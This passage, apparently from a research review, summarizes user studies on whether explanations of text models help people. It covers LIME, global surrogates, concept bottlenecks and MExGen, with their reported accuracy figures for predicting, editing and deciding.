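| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Global surrogate, highlights | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Global surrogate, highlights and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved participants' guesses. However, the group with word lists lowered BERT's confidence by about 14 points more than the group without explanations (interval 8.7 to 19.9). Highlights alone may also have helped participants lower it, but the interval for that effect included zero.

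This makes sense because a person needs to know only a few influential words to edit a review, whereas predicting the label requires weighing all the evidence in it. The result also gives the surrogate support that agreement on labels can't, because the edits changed BERT's own output. But only about one in five edits used a listed word, so the lists probably don't directly account for the whole effect. Arora and colleagues also didn't test a word list compiled from many LIME explanations, so the advantage may come partly from having a list to learn from rather than from the global surrogate.

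### Deciding whether to follow advice

Many people who receive an explanation want to make a better decision, which doesn't always require predicting the network. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the network alone was more accurate than the people it helped. In one of these studies, people detected fake reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with a network's help, while the network alone reached 87%.

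They therefore chose tasks on which people and networks had similar accuracy. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or to answer reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The networks were versions of RoBERTa. Some participants saw only the network's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words LIME rated most important. For the reasoning questions, a researcher wrote the explanations, so that part of the study didn't test surrogates.

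On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the network 84%. People working with the network were right 89% of the time when they saw its confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights for its answer. This one-point difference was not significant, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

Overall, explanations made people more likely to accept the network's answer whether or not it was right. On beer reviews and reasoning questions, explaining only the network's chosen answer made people more accurate when the network was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The network was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If highlights lead someone to get one more of those 42 right and one fewer of the other 8, their total score doesn't change. On book reviews, however, people corrected the network's mistakes more often with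 highlights than with confidence alone, perhaps because most of those mistakes were easy to spot.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite label when the network was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. It also didn't improve when a researcher, rather than LIME, chose the highlights, so better-looking explanations may not be enough to make people more accurate.

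#### Concepts that people can check

A concept bottleneck gives people more to check than a set of highlighted words. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In the first of two studies, 363 people each classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The bottleneck used a small, older text encoder and six concepts, including time pressure and a request for a reply. It classified eight of the ten emails correctly. Because the bottleneck made the predictions itself, it was a self-explaining network rather than a surrogate.

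Participants were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw only the bottleneck's answer, and 83% when they also saw which concepts it had detected. The difference between 81% and 83% was not significant. But on emails that the bottleneck got wrong, participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer (p = .047).

LIME's highlights on beer reviews had the opposite effect. Readers can compare each concept with the email and may notice a wrong one, whereas highlights for the chosen label mostly support the answer. The baselines also differ, because Bogani and colleagues compared concepts with a label alone, while Bansal and colleagues' baseline also showed the network's confidence. Part of the benefit might disappear if every condition showed the bottleneck's confidence.

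Another group could switch concepts on or off and see how the answer changed. They switched a concept more often when the bottleneck had detected it wrongly (22% of the time) than when it had detected it correctly (9%). Yet their accuracy was also 83%, and 36% of the group never changed a concept.

The second study used photographs of two sparrow species, so it provides only indirect evidence about text. Participants were right 79% of the time with only the bottleneck's answer and 83% when they could change concepts, but the difference was not significant. Those who did change concepts were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than with the answer alone. They may have been more motivated, although leaving out inactive participants made no such difference in the email study.

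### Explanations of models that write text

The evidence from people is weaker for surrogates of text-generating models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed 88 machine-learning practitioners MExGen explanations of news summaries written by a model with 306 million parameters. The researchers asked them which explanation better showed how the model had produced the summary, but didn't ask them to predict what the model would do with another article.

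With the LIME-based version, 54.5% chose explanations that measured changes in the output by similarity of meaning, and 35.2% chose those that used the model's own probabilities. But in the automated tests, explanations based on probabilities scored well on every measure. The survey therefore measures what people find convincing, which the researchers acknowledge isn't necessarily the same as fidelity.

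*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) recruited 28 volunteers, but it covers language models' explanations of their own behavior, not explanations from surrogate models.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tests MExGen on a counterfactual task, with the language model GPT-5-mini in place of people. GPT-5-mini received a passage, a question and a target model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The test covered 1,204 pairs of questions and three small target models. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions compared with no explanation.

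| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen's top sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| MExGen's top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| MExGen's top evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The target model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Quoting a sentence improved GPT-5-mini's predictions much more than quoting a single word, which suggests that surrogates of these models should score whole sentences. But rewriting MExGen's evidence more fluently removed most of the gain. The quotation may have helped partly by prompting GPT-5-mini to answer in the passage's words, as the target models often had to. That would improve its predictions without teaching it anything about a particular model.

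Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that wrote it. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers.
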